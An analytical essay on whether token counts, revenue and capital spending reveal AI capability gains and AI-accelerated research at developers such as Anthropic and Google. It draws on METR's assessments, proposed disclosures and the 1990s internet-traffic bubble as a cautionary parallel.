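Falling prices may explain only part of the growth in AI usage. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, cites July 2026 data from the software company Vercel showing that tokens rose 59% and spending rose 37%, while the average price per token fell 13.6%. Rolfes calls this the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper increases the total amount people spend on it. But even at a price elasticity of 1.11, a 13.6% price cut would raise use by only about 18%, so something else must have raised it by a further 35%.

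Improvements in capability often also lower prices. If a new model costs as much per token as the old one but does more, the price of a given ability has fallen. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates that prices per token, adjusted for quality, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59%. The average list price rose by about 7% a year over the same period.

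The price of matching the original GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years, so customers could have kept the same quality and saved almost all the money. Instead, Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly flat during 2025, while the median token came from a more capable model. The median score on a composite of benchmarks, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Many customers were evidently willing to pay for more ability, but few paid for the most capable models available. In December 2025 the best model scored over 0.7, and 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less.

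### What happens when a better model comes out?

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Claude 4 Sonnet replaced much of 3.7's use in the same way, at nearly the same price. So customers noticed the improvement and switched, but total use hardly changed. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* adds that new models rarely take many customers from rival developers, at least on OpenRouter.

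Demirer and colleagues found that only one release, Grok Code Fast 1, clearly raised OpenRouter's total above its trend. xAI released the model in August 2025 and gave it away through some popular programming tools. The release of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the best programming model at the time, did not clearly raise the total above its trend. The launch of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, also seemed to bring in new use. These cases suggest that price and distribution can change a total more abruptly than ability can. But they are only before-and-after comparisons, which would miss the effect of a capable model that customers took six months to build into their products.

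The higher usage of Google's Gemini 3 Pro may have causes other than greater capability. Pichai said in early 2026 that since its launch the model had consistently processed three times as many tokens a day as Gemini 2.5 Pro. He didn't specify the period for 2.5 Pro. If he meant the months after that model's own launch in the first half of 2025, overall growth could explain nearly all of the difference, because Google's token total rose 2.7-fold between May and October that year. If he meant the same months for both models, many customers may have switched from 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro. The new model may also have used more tokens for the same request.

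The evidence that growing usage reflects greater capability is strongest in programming. Programmers on OpenRouter used models with an average score of 0.51, the highest of any category, compared with 0.32 for translation. They moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, 4 and 4.5 soon after each release. For most of the period a16z studied, Claude models accounted for more than 60% of spending on programming, although open models with similar benchmark scores cost about 90% less. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, had a revenue run-rate above $2.5 billion by February 2026, and Rolfes considers it the main cause of the company's growth. People are unlikely to pay so much more unless the models do something the cheaper ones can't, though convenience and reputation probably helped.

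Which model appears to lead depends on whether usage is measured in tokens or spending. Grok Code Fast 1 overtook Claude in programming tokens while Grok was free in some tools, but Claude still had close to 60% of the spending in November 2025.

Token growth is a poor guide to which company has the most capable model, because usage can grow quickly without the best models, as Google's has. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"* quotes Pichai in July 2026 as seeing "tons of demand" for the cheaper Flash models because of their balance of performance and cost. The cost of an AI Mode response had fallen to its lowest level since launch, even though Google was using more powerful models. Pichai also acknowledged that Google needed to improve at programming and would need a larger base model to catch up with the leaders. Google's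 API traffic had still more than doubled in the previous two quarters.

### Why did Anthropic's growth slow?

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter of 2026, while AI models continued to improve. Nobody seems to have observed progress slowing by about two thirds, as it would have if revenue growth measured it directly.

**Competition.** Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had become worse in practice relative to its rivals'. People disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Customers also worried about data retention with Anthropic's Fable model, which could deter a business however capable the model was. But competition from OpenAI can't explain the whole slowdown. OpenAI's revenue rose by about $3.3 billion between the two quarters. Even if all of that would otherwise have gone to Anthropic, Anthropic's revenue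 would have grown by 75%, only about half the previous rate. Google's API traffic grew by about 40%, much as it had the quarter before, so there is no sign that customers suddenly moved to Google either.

Discounts and price cuts reduced Anthropic's growth by only about five percentage points. The lower prices probably led customers to use somewhat more, so the true effect on revenue was even smaller.

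**Seasonality.** Anthropic's 2025 revenue gives some support to the idea that usage is weak in the third quarter. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, up 1,206%, which implies about $2.55 billion for the same months of 2025. Nolan and Morningstar give $787 million for the second quarter of 2025 and $1.4 billion for the third, leaving roughly $360 million for the first. Quarterly growth therefore slowed from about 120% in the second quarter to 78% in the third. A proportional slowdown in 2026 would have left growth between 80% and 110%, so seasonality could explain part of the 2026 slowdown but not all of it. The evidence for a seasonal pattern is also thin, because it comes from a single summer when Anthropic was less than a tenth of its current size.

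Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, much of it on short-term capacity, so its spending was at least partly relieving any shortage. The extra capacity that arrived in May may matter more. If customers had been waiting for higher limits, their postponed use would have raised revenue for a couple of months, and growth would have slowed once the backlog was gone.

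Anthropic's revenue run-rate had already passed $65 billion in July, so most of its summer growth came early, and growth picked up again only in October. Either a backlog followed by a quiet August and September or a period of unpopular models would produce that pattern. The October rise makes it less likely that customers had run out of uses for Claude.

Competition, a weak season and the end of a backlog, along with employers' limits on AI spending, could explain most of the slowdown even if AI progress had not slowed. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue still grew by about 48% in the quarter, a pace that would multiply it nearly fivefold in a year.

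The industry-wide evidence ends just before this quarter. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, Azeem Azhar, who runs Exponential View, estimates AI revenue at $110 billion over twelve months and $175 billion at June's annualised rate. By this estimate, revenue grew about as fast in the summer of 2026 as in December 2025. But the total includes what AI developers pay cloud companies for training, which doesn't reflect customer use.

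### Why can use lag behind ability?

A model can be able to do a job long before anyone uses it for that job. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly models improve.

Fixed costs are one reason that improvements in AI's ability can have no effect on a company's usage for a long time and then a large effect all at once. MIT FutureTech gives the example of a bank that has to adapt a model to its own data before the model can answer customers. Suppose this costs $50,000 and each automated conversation then saves $2. The bank needs 25,000 conversations to recover its money. If a better model raises the saving to $2.50, the threshold falls to 20,000. A bank with 22,000 conversations now automates them all, while a bank with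 10,000 still automates none.

Companies are also slow to change models. Demirer and colleagues found that about half of the companies using Microsoft's AI service in mid-2025 used a single model, and most of the others relied on one for over 90% of their use. The study's 2026 journal version, quoted in *KI ist anders*, describes the applications that turn models into usable products as still in their infancy outside a few industries.

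AI still had much room to spread among American firms. In a US Census Bureau survey reported in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, only 18% of them used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms employed a larger share of workers, 32%, because large firms were more likely to use AI. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer.

The firms expected adoption to grow about 1.2-fold within six months, to 22%. Google's API traffic grew 2.2-fold over roughly the same period. The two figures cover different populations, but they suggest that most token growth comes from heavier use by existing customers.

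Usage is a limited measure of current progress because companies adopt AI slowly. Much of this year's growth may come from companies starting to use abilities that models already had a year or two ago. Usage could therefore keep rising for years even if models stopped improving. It could also barely change in the quarter after a sudden advance in ability, especially if the advance helped with work that few companies had organised for AI.

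### The best usage evidence of capability

Customers' choices between models are better evidence of capability than total usage. If customers pay several times as much for one model when a cheaper one is just as easy to use, and keep doing so after comparing the results, they must value something the cheaper model lacks. Programming has the best evidence of this kind, which is one reason to give Claude Code's revenue more weight than Google's token total.

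Paid use of AI for new kinds of work is also good evidence that it is becoming more capable. If a category had almost no paid use before a model's release and has steady use six months later at the same price, the model can probably do something its predecessors couldn't. Use in the first few weeks is weaker evidence because it may come from free trials or curiosity. Growth in a category that was already large is harder to interpret, since more people may just be using an ability that earlier models already had.

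Counts of finished tasks would be better than token counts for both purposes. Suppose the same customers complete 30% more programming tasks a month after an upgrade, with no change in price and no increase in manual corrections. Longer outputs alone wouldn't produce that result. To compare customers over time, a company would also have to adjust for task difficulty, because people tend to give better models harder tasks.

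Demirer and colleagues say the ideal way to measure how customers substitute between models would be to give randomly chosen users access to a new model. The same design would also be the cleanest test of capability. A developer could release a model to a random half of its customers a month early, at the old model's price and usage limits, and count how much work each half finished. Any large difference would have to come from the model, since both groups would face the same season, competitors and budgets.

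## Would usage figures reveal AI speeding up its own development?

An AI takeoff would probably begin inside AI companies, while usage figures mostly cover activity outside them. When a researcher at Anthropic asks Claude to design an experiment, the request adds nothing to revenue or to a count of customers' tokens, and appears in the company's accounts only as part of its research costs. The researcher may also be using a model that customers can't buy yet.

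### Staff use and automated research

Companies use AI internally for much more than research. At Google, an agent that fixes a bug in an email program and an agent that runs experiments for the next Gemini model both add to the internal token count, but only the experiments speed up AI development directly. Most of the Meta employees who together used 60 trillion tokens in a month don't train models, so even a huge internal total is weak evidence of automated research.

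Anthropic has published figures that separate the two better. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February. "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Claude collaborated on about 90% of the work, meaning it did large pieces under close human direction. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap.

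About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August. If each generated 35 tokens a second around the clock, they would generate about 91 billion tokens a day, a little over half of what DeepSeek's service generated for its users on one day in February 2025. The agents would read far more tokens than they generated, and they may run faster, but they pause while their programs run. So automated research at a leading developer could be hard to notice even in a token total that included it.

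Measures of staff output have their own problems. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on that figure and raises questions about the poll's wording and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

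### Moving chips from customers to research

Suppose a company has 100 units of computing and uses 60 for customers and 40 for research. Over a year, better software doubles the work each unit can do, and the company moves 20 units from customers to research.

| | Customers | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Units before | 60 | 40 |
| Units after | 40 | 60 |
| Effective computing after, at twice the efficiency | 80 | 120 |
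| Growth | 1.33-fold | 3-fold |

If the mix of requests stays the same, customer tokens rise by a third while effective research computing triples. Revenue wouldn't rise if the price per token fell by a quarter. Capital spending wouldn't show the change either, because the company hasn't bought any chips. If the company had kept the 20 units serving customers, customer tokens would have doubled, so the shift towards research looks like weaker demand to outsiders.

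The same public figure is also compatible with very different changes in research.

| What the company did | Customer tokens | Effective research computing |
|---|---|---|
| Moved 20 units to research and doubled efficiency | Up by a third | Triples |
| Kept the same split and raised efficiency by a third | Up by a third | Up by a third |
| Moved 20 units to customers with no gain in efficiency | Up by a third | Halves |

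Whether companies can move chips this easily is debatable. Policy researcher Lennart Heim, quoted by ChinaTalk, says research and customers constantly compete for computing power. A reader objected that research teams get fixed budgets in advance and always queue enough experiments to use them up. That is a good reason to doubt that chips move back and forth every hour, but a company can still set a bigger research budget for the next quarter. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, describes software that lets the company use its chips interchangeably for developing models, speeding up internal work and serving customers.

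AI-assisted research also gives a company a reason to move chips towards research. Tadepalli uses a simple model of how research depends on labour and computing:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Here labour includes work done by AI. If AI quadruples research labour, an extra chip for research yields about 2.1 times as much progress as before (4^0.55 = 2.1), so the developer has more reason to move chips from serving customers to research. In the example above, tripling effective research computing would make progress about 64% faster even with no change in labour.

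AI-driven research could grow without changing even the split of computing between customers and research. In one week of July, it took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute. If R&D took 60% of the company's computing, AI-driven research took about 7% of the total. Anthropic could have doubled that share by taking chips from experiments that people were running, without taking any from customers.

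### An unreleased model and 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

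The model had no public users at the time, so its ability did not show up in customer tokens or revenue. Counting the project's own tokens would hardly have made it more visible. If the model used 10 million tokens per problem, which is only a guess, the whole project took 40 billion. In March, OpenAI's API was already processing more than that every three minutes. At a billion tokens per problem, the project would have matched about four and a half hours of API traffic.

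The manuscripts show that a company can have a considerably more capable model than its customers are using, and that a fairly small amount of inference can reveal that capability. But proving theorems isn't AI research, and the manuscripts don't show that the model sped up OpenAI's own work.

### Getting more from each experiment

Choosing better experiments can also speed up research. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure this skill in language models, calls it research taste and describes it as a multiplier on computing, because a model with good taste learns more from the same number of chip-hours.

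*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests AI models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent runs them, so programming skill matters less to the result. The model is compared with the best attempt at each task from a group of 24 human experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as those best attempts, meaning it could get equally far with about 43% of the computing.

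Models' efficiency on the test had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which would be a 16-fold gain per year if it continued. On the same trend, the leading model in December would have needed more than four times as much compute as the best human attempts.

If all of a company's experiments became 2.3 times as efficient, Tadepalli's formula would treat this as 2.3 times the R&D compute, and progress would be about 45% faster. The company would need no more chips and only a few more tokens, since choosing an experiment takes far less computing than running it. The real gain is probably smaller. Eight tasks are a narrow sample, and a company's own researchers know things about its systems that recruited experts don't. Final training runs also use part of R&D compute, and choosing better experiments might not reduce the amount they need.

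### What Anthropic's filing and METR report

Anthropic's S-1 describes using AI to build AI as central to the business. Mowshowitz reads the company's core plan as "closing the loop", Anthropic's phrase for agents becoming able to build and train models themselves. He notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company selling shares has an incentive to make such a goal sound close, but the filing also refers to a specific threshold.

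Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes the S-1 as saying that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. The threshold has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to research.
- The automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

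Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold.

METR's team spent 11 weeks on that investigation between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4-fold if the analysis includes other companies' models. The evidence also provides little information about messier work without clear answers.

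Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high, because if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company would have wanted to expand R&D compute to match. On that assumption, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Both explanations depend on quantities that outsiders can't see. Epoch AI's estimates of each developer's compute, for instance, combine research, training and inference.

Anthropic's revenue growth was slowing sharply just as METR was investigating the acceleration in AI progress, so someone who had only the revenue figures might have concluded that progress was slowing.

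Over a longer period, the two moved together more closely, because revenue growth sped up in the first half of 2026. But Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, and by the company's own measure Claude was leading none of its research as late as February 2026. So revenue can grow about tenfold in a year without automated research.

### Would the acceleration show up eventually?

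The best argument for usage figures is that an AI company can't hide its progress for long. It sells the models its research produces, and better models should attract more use. Research agents also use a lot of tokens, so a company that counts its own use will report a larger total as these agents spread. The sixfold rise in use of Google's internal developer tools in the spring of 2026 shows how quickly that can happen.

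In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looks for this effect in the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. That revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd points out that much of this apparent acceleration comes from changes in the companies' shares of the total. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate moved towards tenfold as Anthropic's share grew.

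The effect can be large. Suppose two companies start with equal revenue, and one grows 3.5-fold a year while the other grows tenfold. Their combined revenue rises 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it makes up most of the total, since the industry as a whole would then be growing faster.

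Even if better models raise revenue, they take time to do so. If a company's research pace doubles in January, by the end of June it has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. It might release the resulting model in August, and customers might spend the autumn moving their work to it. The speedup would then first show clearly in quarterly revenue about nine months after it began.

A nine-month delay matters little if research settles at twice its old speed. But if the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Revenue would then confirm the takeoff only after most of it had happened.

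An AI company needs customers' money to pay for chips, which limits how far it can favour research over serving them. That limit may be weak for a while. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for computing at its third-quarter rate for about three years. But it also has around $800 billion of computing commitments, so it can't neglect its customers indefinitely.

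### Disclosures that would help

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of automated research and its effects, several of which would fill gaps in the usage figures. One is how computing is divided among research activities, since automation could shift it towards internal inference. Others are the number of researchers and how they spend their time. If researchers spent less time writing code and more time reviewing what AI had written, that would be strong evidence of automation. Headcount is harder to interpret, because it could fall if AI was doing the work or rise if AI made each remaining human task more valuable.

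Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking the capital share, which is computing's share of all R&D spending. This share changes little once computing makes up most of the budget. A company that spends $9 billion on research computing and $1 billion on researchers has a capital share of 90%, and doubling the computing raises it only to about 95%. R&D compute per researcher would show the change much more clearly, because it would double if the number of researchers stayed the same.

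No single disclosure would be enough, but some of the most useful would be these:

| Disclosure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tokens by purpose | Whether agents are doing research or helping with other work | Agents that reread long sessions inflate the count |
| Internal tokens from unreleased models | How much work depends on abilities that customers can't buy | Routine testing of a new model also uses tokens |
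| R&D compute per researcher, in chip-hours | How much computing each person directs | It rises whenever a company buys chips faster than it hires |
| Share of research tasks that AI leads | How far automation has gone | It depends on what counts as a task and as leading |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed test score | Whether research is producing faster progress | Better data can lower it too, whoever did the research |

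In the 100-unit example, R&D chip-hours would show the rise from 40 units to 60, and the efficiency measure could help reveal the rest. Neither would show whether AI or people had done the research, so the share of tasks led by AI also matters.

Anthropic has started to publish some of this. In its September disclosure, it also said it planned to give outside evaluators access to internal data comparable to what its own risk teams have. It urged other developers to report similar figures.

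Outside checks would help because a company can hide a lot through its choice of words. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

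Secrecy is the main obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Companies could reveal less by publishing changes instead of amounts. For example, they could report R&D compute per researcher each quarter as an index, with January set to 100. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with public totals for the whole industry.

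Someone would also have to decide which values should trigger action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic has reported measures of automation without saying what values would make it limit the automation. Anthropic's safety policy does set a threshold of a doubling in the overall pace of progress. But even after 11 weeks with access to the company's internal data, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes values both below and above that threshold.

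## Is usage a less speculative signal than capital spending?

Outsiders can see little of the research inside AI companies but much of what the companies spend. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five large technology companies planned to invest up to $828 billion in 2026. The total comes from the companies' guidance, which is their public forecasts of their own results. The January figures below come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

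| Company | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175 billion to $185 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $115 billion to $135 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion |
| SpaceX | not in Fitzgerald's table | up to $88 billion |

The first four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. All four now plan to spend more than they forecast in January. Microsoft trimmed its guidance by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries from outside suppliers. A fall in capital spending therefore doesn't always mean a company expects less demand.

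Over a longer period, growth has been steady. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew by 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with Epoch AI's projection of $155.1 billion. If the trend continues, they will spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

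The companies can no longer pay for this growth from the cash their businesses generate. Epoch AI found that their operating cash flow was growing by only about 23% a year, and that on those trends capital spending would overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, four of the five companies in the table had capital spending above their operating cash flow. Further growth depends increasingly on the expectations of lenders and shareholders, as well as on managers' actions.

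Alphabet publishes both its capital spending and its API token rate every quarter, so its October results allow a direct comparison of the two. The spending figures come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

| Quarter | Capital spending | API tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $24.0 billion | 7 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $27.9 billion | 10 billion |
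| Q1 2026 | $35.7 billion | over 16 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $44.9 billion | about 22 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $51.4 billion | nearly 32 billion |

Over the year, capital spending rose 2.1-fold and the token rate 4.6-fold. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. So the two measures in dollars roughly agree with each other, while the token rate suggests much faster growth. Part of the difference is that each dollar buys more computing every year. The computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found. (Cloud revenue also includes chip rentals and storage, which don't appear in the token rate.)

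### Promises to spend

Capital spending records only what a company has already bought. Purchase commitments are contracts for future purchases, so they extend much further ahead. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet had $924.4 billion of them at the end of September, for chips, servers and electricity but also for video rights. That is about seven times its quarterly revenue.

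The gap is far wider at Anthropic. The company earned $17.0 billion in the third quarter and, according to its filing of 2 November, had about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would need more than 13 years to earn that much.

The commitments are less extreme than they sound because they cover many years. Forlini reports that contracts in the original filing last from one to 20 years. If, for illustration, Anthropic had to pay the $895 billion evenly over seven years, it would owe about $128 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, it was already spending nearly $40 billion a year on computing. To keep earning $1.70 for each dollar spent on computing, it would need revenue of about $217 billion a year, or 3.2 times its third-quarter pace. Revenue would reach that level in three quarters if it kept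 growing by 47% a quarter, and in about three years if growth fell to 10% a quarter.

Anthropic could also drop some of the contracts. Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure deals in the original filing, of which 70% are non-cancellable. Forlini's total from the same filing is between $542 billion and $567 billion, so the total for commitments, like a token count, depends on what one includes.

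Anthropic's own capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of the year, because its suppliers build most of what it uses. Alphabet's customers had signed contracts for $567.7 billion of future revenue by the end of September, and that backlog presumably includes Anthropic's orders, since Google is one of its main cloud suppliers. Anthropic can therefore place an order based on a forecast, and Alphabet can cite that order as evidence of demand when it builds more.

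### Five tests

| Test | Token volume | Revenue | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on forecasts | Very low | Very low, unless someone treats a run-rate as a forecast | High, since the assets must earn money for years |
| Timing | Describes recent use, but many companies publish irregularly | Describes the last quarter | Comes before the use it pays for, often by a year or more |
| Outside audit | None | Annual accounts only | Annual accounts only; never guidance |
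| Ease of inflation | Easy | Harder, because somebody has to pay | Hard, though dearer chips raise it |
| Closeness to capability | Loose | Closest when customers choose between models | Indirect, through the computing it provides for later models |

Auditors check the revenue and capital spending in listed companies' annual accounts, but no outside auditor checks token totals. Quarterly figures don't get the same audit, and Alphabet's October accounts are unaudited. Still, a company that publishes a false figure in its quarterly accounts risks legal action, and auditors will examine the full year a few months later.

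Capital spending is also easier to compare across companies than token counts are. Companies do define it differently when they announce it. Microsoft includes new finance leases, which are long rentals that accounting rules treat much like purchases, while Alphabet counts only cash payments. However, Epoch AI made the figures comparable by taking the parts from each company's filings and adding them up the same way. Nobody could do that for token counts, because companies don't publish the parts that make them up.

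Capital spending has its own problems as a measure. If memory prices double, a company can spend more and install fewer servers. About 35% of Alphabet's third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure was for data centres, which can last up to 40 years, so that part is a poor guide to how much computing the company will have next year.

Capital spending is more speculative than token volume in that it depends more on the future, but past token volumes are harder to check. Revenue depends less on the future than capital spending does and is easier to check than token volume. This makes it the better usage signal, although heavily subsidised use can still distort it.

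### When internet traffic doubled every 100 days

A usage figure that nobody could check helped to cause one of the largest investment mistakes of the 1990s. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce stated in a white paper, *The Emerging Digital Economy*, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic that does so grows 12.6-fold in a year:

annual growth = 2^(365 ÷ 100) = 12.6

*off-topic* (Odlyzko, 2010), a message to a mailing list of network engineers, traces where the claim came from. The white paper credited UUNET, a large operator of internet backbones (the long-distance links that carry traffic between networks), and cited a paper by the software company Inktomi, which named UUNET's Mike O'Dell as the source. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes a different reference for the same claim, a telephone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power.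 Neither reference is to a published measurement.

O'Dell's original claim was probably narrower. According to *Re* (Odlyzko, 2010), a later message in the same discussion, O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore were mostly talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network between 1997 and 2001. Others who repeated the figure applied it to traffic on the whole internet.

Other prominent people made similar claims. Reed Hundt, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, who ran Level 3, a company that sold capacity on optical fibre, told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He offered this as proof that the US supply of fibre couldn't meet demand within the next few years.

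The claim had once been nearly true. Traffic on US backbones rose from about 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 to about 1,500 in December 1996, doubling every 112 days. But Odlyzko found in *Internet growth* that traffic had since gone back to doubling roughly once a year, as it had in the early 1990s.

| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days from 1996 |
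|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 37 million |

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months implied, by the end of 2000, more than a thousand times as much traffic as there was. Odlyzko showed that anyone could have spotted the problem. Doubling at that rate from the end of 1994 would have increased traffic almost 17 million-fold in six years. Shared among 500 million users, the resulting traffic would have averaged about 1.5 million bits a second per user, day and night. Most people had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits a second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

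The claim survived partly because the real figures were hard to get. The US National Science Foundation funded the backbone until the end of 1994 and measured its traffic well. After that, most private operators did not share their traffic figures. According to CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, true growth figures took five years to emerge.

Meanwhile, Commerce Department officials repeated the claim in speeches, and telecommunications companies kept laying cable. Odlyzko thought the claim helped inflate the price of optical networking shares, since a company selling something in permanent shortage can expect almost unlimited profits. A belief in 16-fold annual growth also made it seem worth paying nearly any price to enter the market first. It is hard to say how much cable the companies would have laid without the claim, because traffic doubling every year also justified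 a lot of building.

Capacity grew faster than traffic on the one link for which Odlyzko gives detailed figures, between the United States and the Swiss academic network SWITCH. From May 1996 to February 2001, traffic grew by 88% a year and capacity by 165%, so the share of the link in use fell by about 80%. Some of the spare capacity was useful because it gave people faster responses. But adding capacity did not create much extra traffic. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of its congested link in December 1998, traffic grew a little faster for a short time and then returned to its usual growth rate.

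Accounts can be unreliable too, as the internet case shows. UUNET's owner, WorldCom, admitted in 2002 that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of running costs as capital spending. This made its profits look larger, and its auditor missed it.

Today's token counts have some of the same weaknesses. The companies that publish them sell the service being measured, and it is easy to make a long forecast from a short burst of growth. China's official count rose 3.6-fold between March and June 2026. If it kept growing at that pace for a year, the total would reach about 80 quadrillion tokens a day, or 57 million for every person in China, more than twice what the average Meta employee used at the height of the company's token ranking.

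Epoch AI's estimate that demand for tokens was outgrowing supply also closely resembles Crowe's argument. But Epoch AI warned that the two growth rates were difficult to compare, and the steep rise in chip rents during 2026 was separate evidence of a shortage. By contrast, the price of transmission capacity was falling rapidly, at least on transatlantic links, around the time Crowe predicted a shortage of fibre.

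### The case for capital spending

Capital spending costs a company far more than announcing a token count. Alphabet's third-quarter investment came to 121% of the cash its operations generated, and the company raised $28.7 billion by issuing notes and $12.4 billion by selling shares. Its share price fell by more than 11% on the evening it published these results, partly because of the spending and partly because of disappointing growth in its search business. Managers probably believe their own forecasts if they are willing to accept such costs.

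A sincere forecast can still be wrong, however, as it was for many telecommunications companies that spent real money on cable. And a manager who fears falling behind a rival may build a data centre even if it looks unlikely to pay for itself.

Capital spending may also reflect private knowledge. Google, Meta and SpaceX develop their own models, so the people who approve their budgets can see results that customers won't see for months. If an unreleased model did something remarkable, a company could order more chips long before the model earned any revenue.

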